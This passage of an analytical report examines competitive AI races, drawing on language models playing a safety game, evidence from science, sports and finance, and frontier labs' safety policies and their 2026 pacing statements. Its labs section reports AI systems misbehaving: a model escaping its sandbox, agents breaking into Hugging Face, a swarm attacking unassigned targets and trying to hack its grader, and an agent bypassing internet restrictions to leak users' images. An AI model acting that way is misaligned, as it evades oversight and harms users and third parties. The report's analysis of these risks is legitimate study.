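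Players who chose Unsafe when they were behind may have done so for the extra points, not as a gamble on catching up. Choosing Unsafe earns an extra 1.4 points per round, and only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect those points without risk. By contrast, a player who is sure of winning a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent adds almost 7 percentage points of risk with each Unsafe move. That lowers their expected score by about 7 points, far more than the 1.4 they gain. Players who cared only about money would therefore choose Safe when they were sure to win and Unsafe when they were sure to lose. An AI developer that is behind still faces risk, since its system could cause a disaster whether or not it ever takes the lead.

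### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the game in place of people. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including several small, cheap versions, and ran 30 two-player races with each. The next table shows how often each model chose Unsafe in the first five rounds and which feature of the game best predicted its later choices.

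| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No strong predictor |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

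GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but it barely responded to its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices. Claude Opus 5 came close to following a simple rule, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the 10 percent maximum risk and almost never at 90 percent. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of Unsafe choices fell more gradually, from 100 percent at the lowest risk level to 54 percent at the highest. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12 and 15 percent of the time at every level.

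People also varied more from one another than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of all the races into eleven common patterns of play. Human players appeared in all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's games and 93 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into two. Simulating an AI race with many copies of one model would leave out much of the variety among people.

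Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, in which the two OpenAI models competed against copies of themselves.

| Model and instructions | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no personality | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-loving | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no personality | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind, as one would expect from Fernández Domingos and Han's account of falling behind. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues think this may be a selection effect, because copies that often choose Unsafe are the ones that get ahead. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position.

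The instructions affected the models' play far more than their position in the race did. Going from the most cautious to the most risk-loving description raised the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to how they played. The two results are not directly comparable, because a person's attitude is a trait measured before the race, while a model's description is closer to an order to play a certain way.

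Adding competitors did not steadily make the language models less safe, although Han and colleagues' model predicts that a larger group needs a higher risk before safety spreads. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. This is a weak test of the prediction because each combination of language model, group size and risk level had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs and the prompt's length.

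It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent about expected payoffs. Telling a different story about the same game changed its rate of Unsafe play by as much as 34 percentage points. The larger models may understand the game much better, but they were not given the same check, so their choices could reflect the wording of the prompt as much as the incentives. For now, these results are better evidence about how particular models respond to particular prompts than about how competing companies behave.

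### From players to AI labs

The human players had little money at stake. They received £2 for a session of about twenty minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. Winning the race was worth another £2, and each Unsafe move earned less than 3 pence extra. Some players may therefore have chosen Unsafe out of curiosity or for the pleasure of winning, so the overall rate of Unsafe play is a poor guide to how often a company would cut corners on safety. Differences within the experiment are more informative because everyone played for the same small stakes, but higher stakes could change these too. A player who ignores the difference between a 60 and a 90 percent risk of losing £2 might not ignore it if a company's survival depended on the result.

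A more serious limitation is that the risk is private. If people often choose Unsafe even when only they would suffer, they might do so more often when others would bear part of the harm. But a shared disaster would also give laggards a reason to hold back that they lack in this game.

To test this, researchers could give both players a large sum at the start and take it away from both if either caused a disaster. They could then vary how much each player minded losing the race, which would correspond to enmity in the AI race models. Applying the setback to both players would not be enough, because the loser of a nine-round race has only about 5 to 17 points to lose, while a real developer that loses the race could still lose a great deal in a disaster.

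Some of these results are more likely than others to apply to company managers. Economics laboratories mostly recruit students, and the players in the safety game were 28 years old on average. If students spend more on research when a lead is worth more, managers who are paid to respond to such incentives probably will too. It is less certain that managers would match a rival's unsafe move as readily as an individual with two minutes to decide. A company can consult lawyers and other advisers or talk to the rival, and its decisions involve people who may disagree.

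Companies can only match each other's unsafe moves if they know about them. In the experiment, players saw every Unsafe choice their rival made and the exact risk it had accumulated. An AI lab can see that a rival has released a model early, but usually not which tests it skipped. The experiment is therefore more relevant to visible decisions, such as release dates and published safety commitments, than to what happens inside a lab. It did not test how people behave when they only suspect that a rival has made an unsafe choice.

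## Evidence from other industries and competitions

Players in the safety game had a few pounds at stake, while scientists, racing drivers, weightlifters and fund managers compete for careers and large rewards. Some of their fields keep detailed records of how close competitors were to each other. These records show how careful people are when a rival may be close, how much firms innovate when they are level with their rivals, and when people gamble to catch up. None of them covers a race in which competitors choose how safe to be and one mistake could ruin everybody.

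### Scientists who expect a rival

The best evidence that close rivalry lowers quality comes from structural biology, where researchers compete to be the first to publish each protein's three-dimensional shape. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the data can resolve. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein.

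Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition a team expected, so they used predicted citations as a proxy, because promising proteins attract more teams. They predicted citations from facts known before a project began, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. Compared with proteins at the 10th percentile of predicted citations, those at the 90th were about 4 percentage points more likely to have two teams working on them at once, up from 6 percent. Teams also finished them two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

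Difficulty seems to explain little of the quality gap between more and less promising proteins. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, a good predictor of difficulty, shrinks the gap by only a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary laboratories with the structural genomics consortia, which receive public money to map many proteins and publish papers on only about a fifth of them. The consortia's quality also falls as predicted citations rise, but less steeply. The difference between the two groups, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition, is 0.4 standard deviations of quality and more than four months of work. On the least promising proteins, ordinary laboratories did about as well as the consortia, so they were not careless in general.

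The comparison's main weakness is that it removes the effect of hidden difficulty only if difficulty affects both groups equally. Hill and Stein avoided this problem in a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told them, at random, that another team was either very likely (over 90 percent) or very unlikely (under 10 percent) to be working on it. Those expecting a rival said they would finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. Planned checks fell much less, by 3.4 percent on an index of six kinds of care and by 5 to 10 percent for repeating key experiments or running extra ones. This drop may be small because scientists are reluctant to admit skipping checks, or because they save most of the time elsewhere. Only about one in ten invited scientists replied, but more than 8,000 researchers in other fields gave broadly similar answers.

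The prize in these races is fairly modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that winners get more attention, but teams beaten to a result are only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. People therefore hurry even without a winner-takes-all prize, which weakens the argument that AI developers have little reason to race because their competition has no finish line.

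Structural biologists can't see how far their rivals have got, so these results are about the fear of a close rival. They leave open what happens when two teams know they are equally far along.

### Racing drivers and close rivals

In motor racing, competitors know exactly where they stand, and the danger is partly shared because one driver's crash can knock other cars out of the race. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, studied NASCAR, the American stock car series. They found that drivers with more competitors close enough behind to overtake them in the standings crashed more often.

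Crashes are an imperfect measure of risk-taking. Drivers with similar records probably race near each other, which gives them more chances to collide even if nobody drives more aggressively. The same problem affects a 2018 study of Formula One by Piezunka and colleagues. The management scholar Henrich Greve summarises the study as finding that drivers of similar age collide especially often if they also have similar status, and that they collide more when they are high in the rankings and the season is nearly over.

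Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski (2012), in *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, likewise found more accidents in the end-of-season playoff races. Before the playoffs, a driver's rank relative to the leader predicted accidents better than the number of points did. In most AI race models, by contrast, competitors respond to the size of the gap rather than their rank.

Who a competitor is can matter as much as how close it is. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) uses play-by-play records from the National Football League and reports that teams make riskier choices against rivals than against other opponents. This fits the role of enmity in the AI models, although the study compares opponents rather than positions in a contest.

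### Competition and patents in British industry

The evidence on firms concerns how much they innovate, not how careful they are. In *Competition and Innovation*, the 2005 paper that introduced the one-step duopoly, Aghion and colleagues used data on 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994, grouped into 17 industries for a total of 354 yearly observations. They measured innovation by the firms' American patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and took lower average profit margins to mean more competition.

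Aghion and colleagues found that patenting was highest where profits were about 5 percent of sales. From a fitted curve, they estimated that it was 36 percent lower in an industry with a 10 percent margin and 31 percent lower in one with a 1 percent margin. Cause and effect could run the other way, since a successful innovator can charge more and so make its industry look less competitive. They therefore looked at changes in competition caused by government policy, including the Thatcher-era privatisations and the European single market, and found that the curve hardly changed.

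They also measured how far each firm's productivity fell below that of the best firm in its industry. Industries with smaller gaps patented more at every level of competition, and their curve relating patenting to competition was steeper. More competitive industries had wider gaps. These results fit the step-by-step model, in which firms with similar productivity work hard to get ahead of each other. But an industry's average gap reveals little about any particular pair of rivals, and it can't be used to separate the effort of leaders from that of laggards.

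Later researchers have disagreed about the inverted U:

- Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalysed the same data with a curve that did not have to bend downwards. The inverted U survived with a probability above 99 percent, but only under the assumption that every industry has a curve of the same shape.
- Correa, in *Innovation and competition*, found a break in the same data in the early 1980s, around the time the United States set up a new court for patent appeals. More competition went with more innovation from 1973 to 1982, and there was no relationship afterwards.
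- Hashmi (2013), in *The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, studied American manufacturers and used exchange rates to isolate changes in competition from abroad. Competition went with slightly less innovation.

Hashmi's explanation is that British industries were more neck and neck than American ones, so more of their firms were trying to escape competition. The data support this, though Hashmi accepts that differences between the samples could also be responsible. If the explanation is right, it strengthens the claim that evenly matched firms react to competition differently from unequal ones. The overall curve is less reliable because it depends on pooling industries as different as leather and telecommunications, and on a period when the patent system was changing. It therefore can't be used to predict whether another competitor would speed up AI research or slow it down.

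### Gambling from behind

Weightlifting provides an unusually direct measure of risk, because athletes announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. They get three attempts at each of two kinds of lift, and only the best successful attempt at each counts. Choosing a heavier weight brings a higher score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 41,550 attempts by 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006.

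An athlete's rank changes by about six places on average during a competition. This let Genakos and Pagliero compare the same athlete at different ranks on the same day, so differences in talent or training do not explain the results. Among athletes near the top, those in first place were the most cautious. Announced weights increased as rank fell from first to sixth, where they were at least 1.8 kilograms higher than in first place, or half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Simpler methods gave a difference of about 0.9 kilograms. Below sixth place, athletes became more cautious again, and somewhere between eleventh and seventeenth place they were about as cautious as the leader.

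The prizes seem to explain part of the pattern, because the two largest steps between neighbouring places are from first to second and from third to fourth, where an athlete just misses a medal.

These gambles are small. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so adding 1.8 kilograms lowers it by about two points, compared with an average success rate of 57 percent for second attempts at the first kind of lift. A failed lift also doesn't endanger anyone else. The study is good evidence that position changes people's willingness to take a chance, but weaker evidence that it would make them accept a serious danger.

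The evidence on investment funds is more disputed. Funds compete for new customers partly on their calendar-year results, so a manager who is behind in June has a reason to take more risk. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that mid-year losers increased their volatility more than winners. Genakos and Pagliero cite a similar finding by Chevalier and Ellison (1997). But Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found no such pattern in daily returns and attributed the earlier result to a bias in volatility estimates based on monthly returns.

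Sorting funds by their mid-year results can also create a false pattern. In a rising market, the funds behind in June tend to be those that happened to hold less risk in the first half of the year. Their risk would then probably rise towards its usual level even if no manager looked at the rankings.

The theory doesn't clearly predict a difference between winners and losers either. In the model of Chen and colleagues, when there are several competitors, all start by taking as much risk as they can. So if mid-year winners and losers took similar risks, that would not show that managers ignore their position.

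### How the findings compare

| Evidence | Comfortable leader | Close rivals | Competitor behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | More time and slightly more checks when no rival is likely (survey) | Faster work of lower quality | Not observed |
| Motor racing | Not observed | More crashes | No clear result |
| British patents | Not separated from laggards | More patents | Not separated from leaders |
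| Weightlifting | Less risk than those just behind | More risk | Most risk around sixth place, less further back |
| Investment funds | Smaller rise in volatility, disputed | Not observed | Larger rise in volatility, disputed |

The evidence is most consistent about close rivals. The studies of protein research, motor racing and weightlifting have different weaknesses, but in all three fields, people take more risks or do worse work when the competition is close. Genakos and Pagliero counted a weightlifting contest as close when more than half of an athlete's rivals scored within 10 kilograms of the athlete. Athletes in close contests announced heavier weights, and their chance of lifting any given weight was about 14 percentage points lower.

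There is less evidence about comfortable leaders. The survey of biologists comes closest, but a scientist who expects no rival is alone in the field rather than ahead of someone. In the weightlifting study, being well ahead of the competitor below made athletes bolder when the one above was close. Genakos and Pagliero found that athletes in this position announced 1.2 kilograms more than those with close rivals on both sides, while athletes in the opposite position announced 1.2 kilograms less. The same could apply to a leading AI developer. Unlike a weightlifter in first place, who has nobody left to overtake, it may still have a valuable next step in capability, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model where the leader races because its profits keep growing.

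Choosing less risk also did not make the leaders less likely to fail. At the same weight, an athlete in first place was at least 10 percentage points less likely to succeed than one in sixth, and the lighter weights that leaders chose would recover only about two of those points. Genakos and Pagliero ruled out tiredness and weaker incentives as the main reasons and suspect psychological pressure. An AI company may be less prone to nerves than a single athlete, but pressure could still cause a leading company to make mistakes beyond the risks it chose to take.

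Trailing weightlifters gamble most when they are fairly close behind, much like the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The jump in risk-taking at fourth place suggests that it depends on the distance to the next prize. An AI developer just short of the threshold for a large contract might take more risks than one slightly further from it.

### What carries over to AI

In most of these contests, the person who takes the risk bears most of the harm. A weightlifter who attempts too much weight, for example, loses only that lift. Structural biology, the field with the clearest evidence of corner-cutting, is an exception. A poor structure mostly harms the scientists who need it later, and by one common standard, about 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories are too coarse for designing drugs. Much of the harm from an AI disaster would also fall on others. But biologists who hurry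 have little to fear from their own bad work, while an AI developer could be among the victims of a disaster it caused, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful.

Hill and Stein also found that later teams eventually recovered most of the quality lost to hurried work on proteins. Solving a typical structure again costs about $120,000, and they estimate that such repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971. Developers can likewise fix some AI failures after release, such as a flaw in a coding tool, but they couldn't undo a permanent catastrophe. The prospect of one might make them more careful than biologists are. Yet biologists hurry even though the archive publishes the quality of their work. A company whose customers can't judge how safe its systems are risks less damage to its reputation by skimping on safety.

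The contests also end at known times. A weightlifter knows which attempt is the last, and a fund manager knows when the year ends. A competitor who is behind near the end can catch up only by gambling, and has little to lose by trying. AI developers have no agreed final round, so one that is behind can keep working and hope that the leader has a setback. This should make desperate gambles rarer, unless developers believe that a decisive capability is close. The extra collisions late in the Formula One season suggest that such a belief could also make close rivals more dangerous.

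Finally, the studies differ in what competitors can see. Genakos and Pagliero conclude that revealing rankings leads those just behind to take more risks, which resembles the information hazard in the 2013 precipice model. But weightlifters always know the rankings, so the study had no comparison group without this information. Biologists know little about their rivals' progress and hurry anyway. AI developers fall between the two, since they can see only part of a rival's progress. Hiding progress might spare them the pressure of a visible tie, but if they behave like the biologists, they would still rush whenever they suspected a rival was close.

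## What frontier AI labs have done

AI has no public record of quality like the Protein Data Bank's, so testing the race models against labs' behavior requires combining benchmark scores, company documents, press reports and grades from outside groups. This evidence suggests that the developers nearest the frontier take more precautions than most of those behind them. It also shows that leading labs have slowed down during a close race, which the simplest models do not predict.

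### How far apart the labs are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch measures a trailing developer's lag as the number of months since the best model at the time first reached that developer's current score. In January 2026 it reported that American companies had built every leading model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

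The leading American developers are closer together. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that they are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He was explaining a delay at Anthropic, which looks more generous if the gap is small.

It is harder to say which of them is in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, considered Anthropic the winner in September 2026, citing two consecutive profitable quarters and its success against OpenAI. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its new GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent model that same month. Both could be right, since a company can lead in sales without having the most capable model. The race models don't separate sales from capability, because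 in them capability decides who wins or how much each firm earns.

Released models also give an incomplete picture. In November 2026 OpenAI published its internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). 新智元's article *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026) gives 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for a model OpenAI has not released. (Standard perplexity can't fall below 1, so OpenAI must have rescaled it.) The score fell by less than 0.10 from 2022 to the end of 2025 and by at least 0.16 in the next eleven months. At that average rate, the unreleased model is up to two months ahead of the released one. The gap between American rivals is not much larger, so a ranking of public models could easily put the wrong lab first.

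OpenAI's measure can't settle the ranking either. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses much of what models gain from step-by-step reasoning, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). OpenAI also calculated perplexity on its own private code, so outsiders can't check the result. Each lab therefore knows its own progress far better than its rivals'. This is closest to the private-information condition in the 2013 precipice model, where a team's safety depends on its own capability and not on the actual gap between teams.

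### Grades, budgets and testing time

The broadest comparison of safety efforts is the AI Safety Index, a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. A panel of experts grades each company in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The two 2025 editions gave these overall grades.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
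| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− |

The three companies usually at the frontier got the three best grades, which fits the prediction that developers in front are safer. But the grades reward disclosure, so companies that publish long safety reports in English will do better. The leading firms are also rich enough to fund both fast development and safety teams. Anthropic got the best grade in both editions without a clear lead in capability, and its founders made safety part of its mission from the start. No company got better than a D in December on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI smarter than people.

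The index measures a company's precautions, but readers can learn little from it about what the company gives up to take them. The share of computing power a company devotes to safety would be more informative, but companies seldom disclose it. OpenAI made the best-known promise of such a share in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

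Testing time is the other measure outsiders sometimes see. It reflects effort rather than results, and a week of automated tests might find more problems than a month of manual ones. A short testing period is more worrying when the testers say they needed longer.

xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 is the clearest case of a developer arriving from behind with fewer visible precautions. The model scored at or near the top of several benchmarks, but xAI released it without the safety report that its rivals usually publish. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a report the following month. This resembles the close laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the one near enough to win by a shortcut, though a missing report is not proof of missing tests.

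### OpenAI as its lead shrank

Comparing one company with itself at different times removes some of the differences in mission and culture. OpenAI is the best company to study this way because its lead has changed the most. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, no rival had a comparable model, and OpenAI had spent about six months making the model safer.

OpenAI's lead had shrunk considerably by January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public one. Altman responded on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months previously. Some testers of the forthcoming o3 model had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that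 some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months of testing.

OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts could be true. The evaluation group METR wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time with simple tools, which at least shows that one outside group wanted more time.

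These events follow the pattern the one-shot contests predict. A smaller lead came with less testing time, and Altman connected the new competitor to releasing models sooner. But between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI also gained hundreds of millions of users, saw its board try and fail to remove Altman, lost many of its safety researchers and began releasing models far more often. More frequent releases would shorten the testing of each one even without a rival. Companies in better positions also skimped on safety. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest models available, in March 2025 and published the model's safety report about three weeks later. Google called the release experimental and said it had tested the model beforehand.

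The pattern changed in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later wrote that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September and had lost ground to competitors as a result. This may have been the same pause or a second one. OpenAI was in a close race both when it shortened its tests and when it stopped training.

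By then, AI looked more dangerous. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had assigned, sacrificed individual members for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. 凤凰网科技 mentions other incidents, including an agent that got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and leaked users' images. Such news matters a great deal in models where the damage can exceed the prize or the hazard can rise, as in those of Roussel and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh. It would matter less in the 2013 model, where a disaster is no worse than losing when enmity is 1.

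The August pause covered only parts of OpenAI's frontier development, according to Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A lab can hold back its next model without slowing sales of its latest one, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about two weeks after news of the pause.

### Safety policies that mention rivals

Frontier developers publish frameworks that specify which safeguards a model needs before they will train or release it. Three of these frameworks address what competitors do, each in a different way.

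In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase it, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

OpenAI's clause is close to the conditionally safe strategy in the model of Han and colleagues, except that OpenAI would stay slightly above its rival's level of safety instead of matching it. If every developer had the same clause, nobody would be the first to lower its safeguards, and if someone did, the others could lower theirs too, but not any further. The clause would prevent the fall to zero safety in the 2013 model, which requires each team to go below the other, but the least careful developer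 would still set the level for everybody.

The condition about added danger could also be hard to meet. The reasoning is that a second dangerous system makes little difference once one is available. That is true if, for example, criminals can already get the same help from the first system, but not if each system can cause a disaster on its own. In the earlier example of two firms, if either can cause a disaster, the second firm's decision to skimp on safety raises the total risk from 46 to 64 percent.

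The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says that adopting its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It argues that some precautions do little for society unless everyone takes them. Securing one company's model against theft protects nobody if a thief can steal an equally capable one from a competitor. The closest race model is the two-firm table with enmity at 0.5, where a firm benefits from being careful only if it expects its rival to be careful too. Such a policy depends on trust, and a company that waits to see what others do can't start the cooperation itself.

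Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company not to train models beyond a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Time reported in February 2026 that a new version had dropped this promise. The new version committed Anthropic to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders both believed it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that commitments by one company made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

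This policy comes closer than any other to the result of the 2013 model with public information, in which a developer that can see its lead uses it to invest in safety and a developer without one does not. The policy has the same weakness as the model, which is that someone has to know who is ahead. A lab's public models lag its internal ones by about two months, so Anthropic's executives could sincerely conclude that they were not leading when they were. They would also have an incentive to reach that conclusion, because it determines whether they have to slow down.

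### The statements of September 2026

By early September 2026, staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic were warning in public. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Curi and colleagues describe executives who believed they could not safely slow the race alone and wanted governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

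On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a misaligned swarm might do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

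The plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needed government help because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

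The other companies responded within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The table also shows what each company had done by early December.

| Company | Statement on September 12 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei calls for pacing and promises embedded evaluators | Signed the White House Accord, let in evaluators, delayed training its next model |
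| OpenAI | Altman agrees and says OpenAI won't go public in 2026 | Signed the Accord, disclosed its September pause, proposed a limit on superintelligence |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Musk writes "Dario is right" | Signed the Accord |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis supports the direction but says the details need work | Google signed the Accord |

Altman also acknowledged that shifting the focus to safety would have drawbacks, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Musk's support was the most surprising because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. A company that is behind has a reason to want the leaders to slow down. Musk also had a financial interest in one of the leaders, Anthropic, because it was paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Global Times. In the models'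 terms, such payments lower enmity because the supplier benefits from its rival's success.

A company risks little by agreeing with an essay, and none of the three replies set a date or a speed. But the replies are some evidence of which game the executives think they are playing. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin describes the situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which no company wants to slow down without an assurance that the others won't take advantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, though, an assurance wouldn't help, because a firm does better by racing even when it is sure its rival will hold back. If the executives meant what they said, their situation is closer to the version with lower enmity, in which mutual care is stable once firms trust each other.

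Amodei said that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much time as they were ahead of China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. This is the 2013 formula at enmity 1, where a leader uses exactly its lead for safety. That lead may be too short. Amodei thought that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, but if the average gap of seven months still held, American companies could slow down by only seven months. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a bigger lead. Amodei asked for both, supporting tighter controls on chip exports and on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

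### The charge that incumbents were protecting themselves

David Sacks, a former AI official in the Trump administration, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an industry's attempt to get rules that suit it. Karpf, from the other side of politics, had a similar suspicion. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself when the company asking for a slower race was winning it and about to sell shares.

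Chinese analysts made the most detailed case. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the front-runners wanted to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and testing while newcomers struggle. The newspaper also listed computing deals worth well over $150 billion that Anthropic had recently signed, and cited The Wall Street Journal's observation that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. Global Times is a state newspaper and has an interest in the matter, since China's developers would be among those held back. But the contracts and the timing are facts, and a defender of Anthropic still has to explain them.

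The two interpretations are hard to separate because they predict much of the same behaviour. A slowdown that binds every lab would keep the labs in their current order. Amodei presents this as a merit of coordination, which would allow time for alignment work without giving up commercial advantage, while his critics describe it as the motive for supporting a slowdown. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an agreement that keeps the gap fixed is better for the leader than one that lets the follower catch up, even though the leader sincerely fears the disaster.

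Sacrifices a leading lab makes on its own are better evidence of its motives, which is essentially the point of Sacks's challenge. In September, Anthropic had offered only the evaluators.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, so the agreement covers American developers both at the front and further back. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

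- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The two-page agreement is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

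The Accord addresses how carefully companies work but not how fast, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. Another weakness is that the auditors report to a company's own board, and none of the four layers lets a rival check whether the company has kept its word. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model works because each firm can see the other slow down. The regular meetings might build some trust, but they are a poor substitute for seeing a competitor's training schedule.

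It also has no Chinese signatories. Around the time of the announcement, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had already said that the United States could not pause because China wouldn't. Amodei's limit therefore still applies, and American companies could give up at most their lead over China.

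### From promises to delays

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. The following month METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without help from AI.

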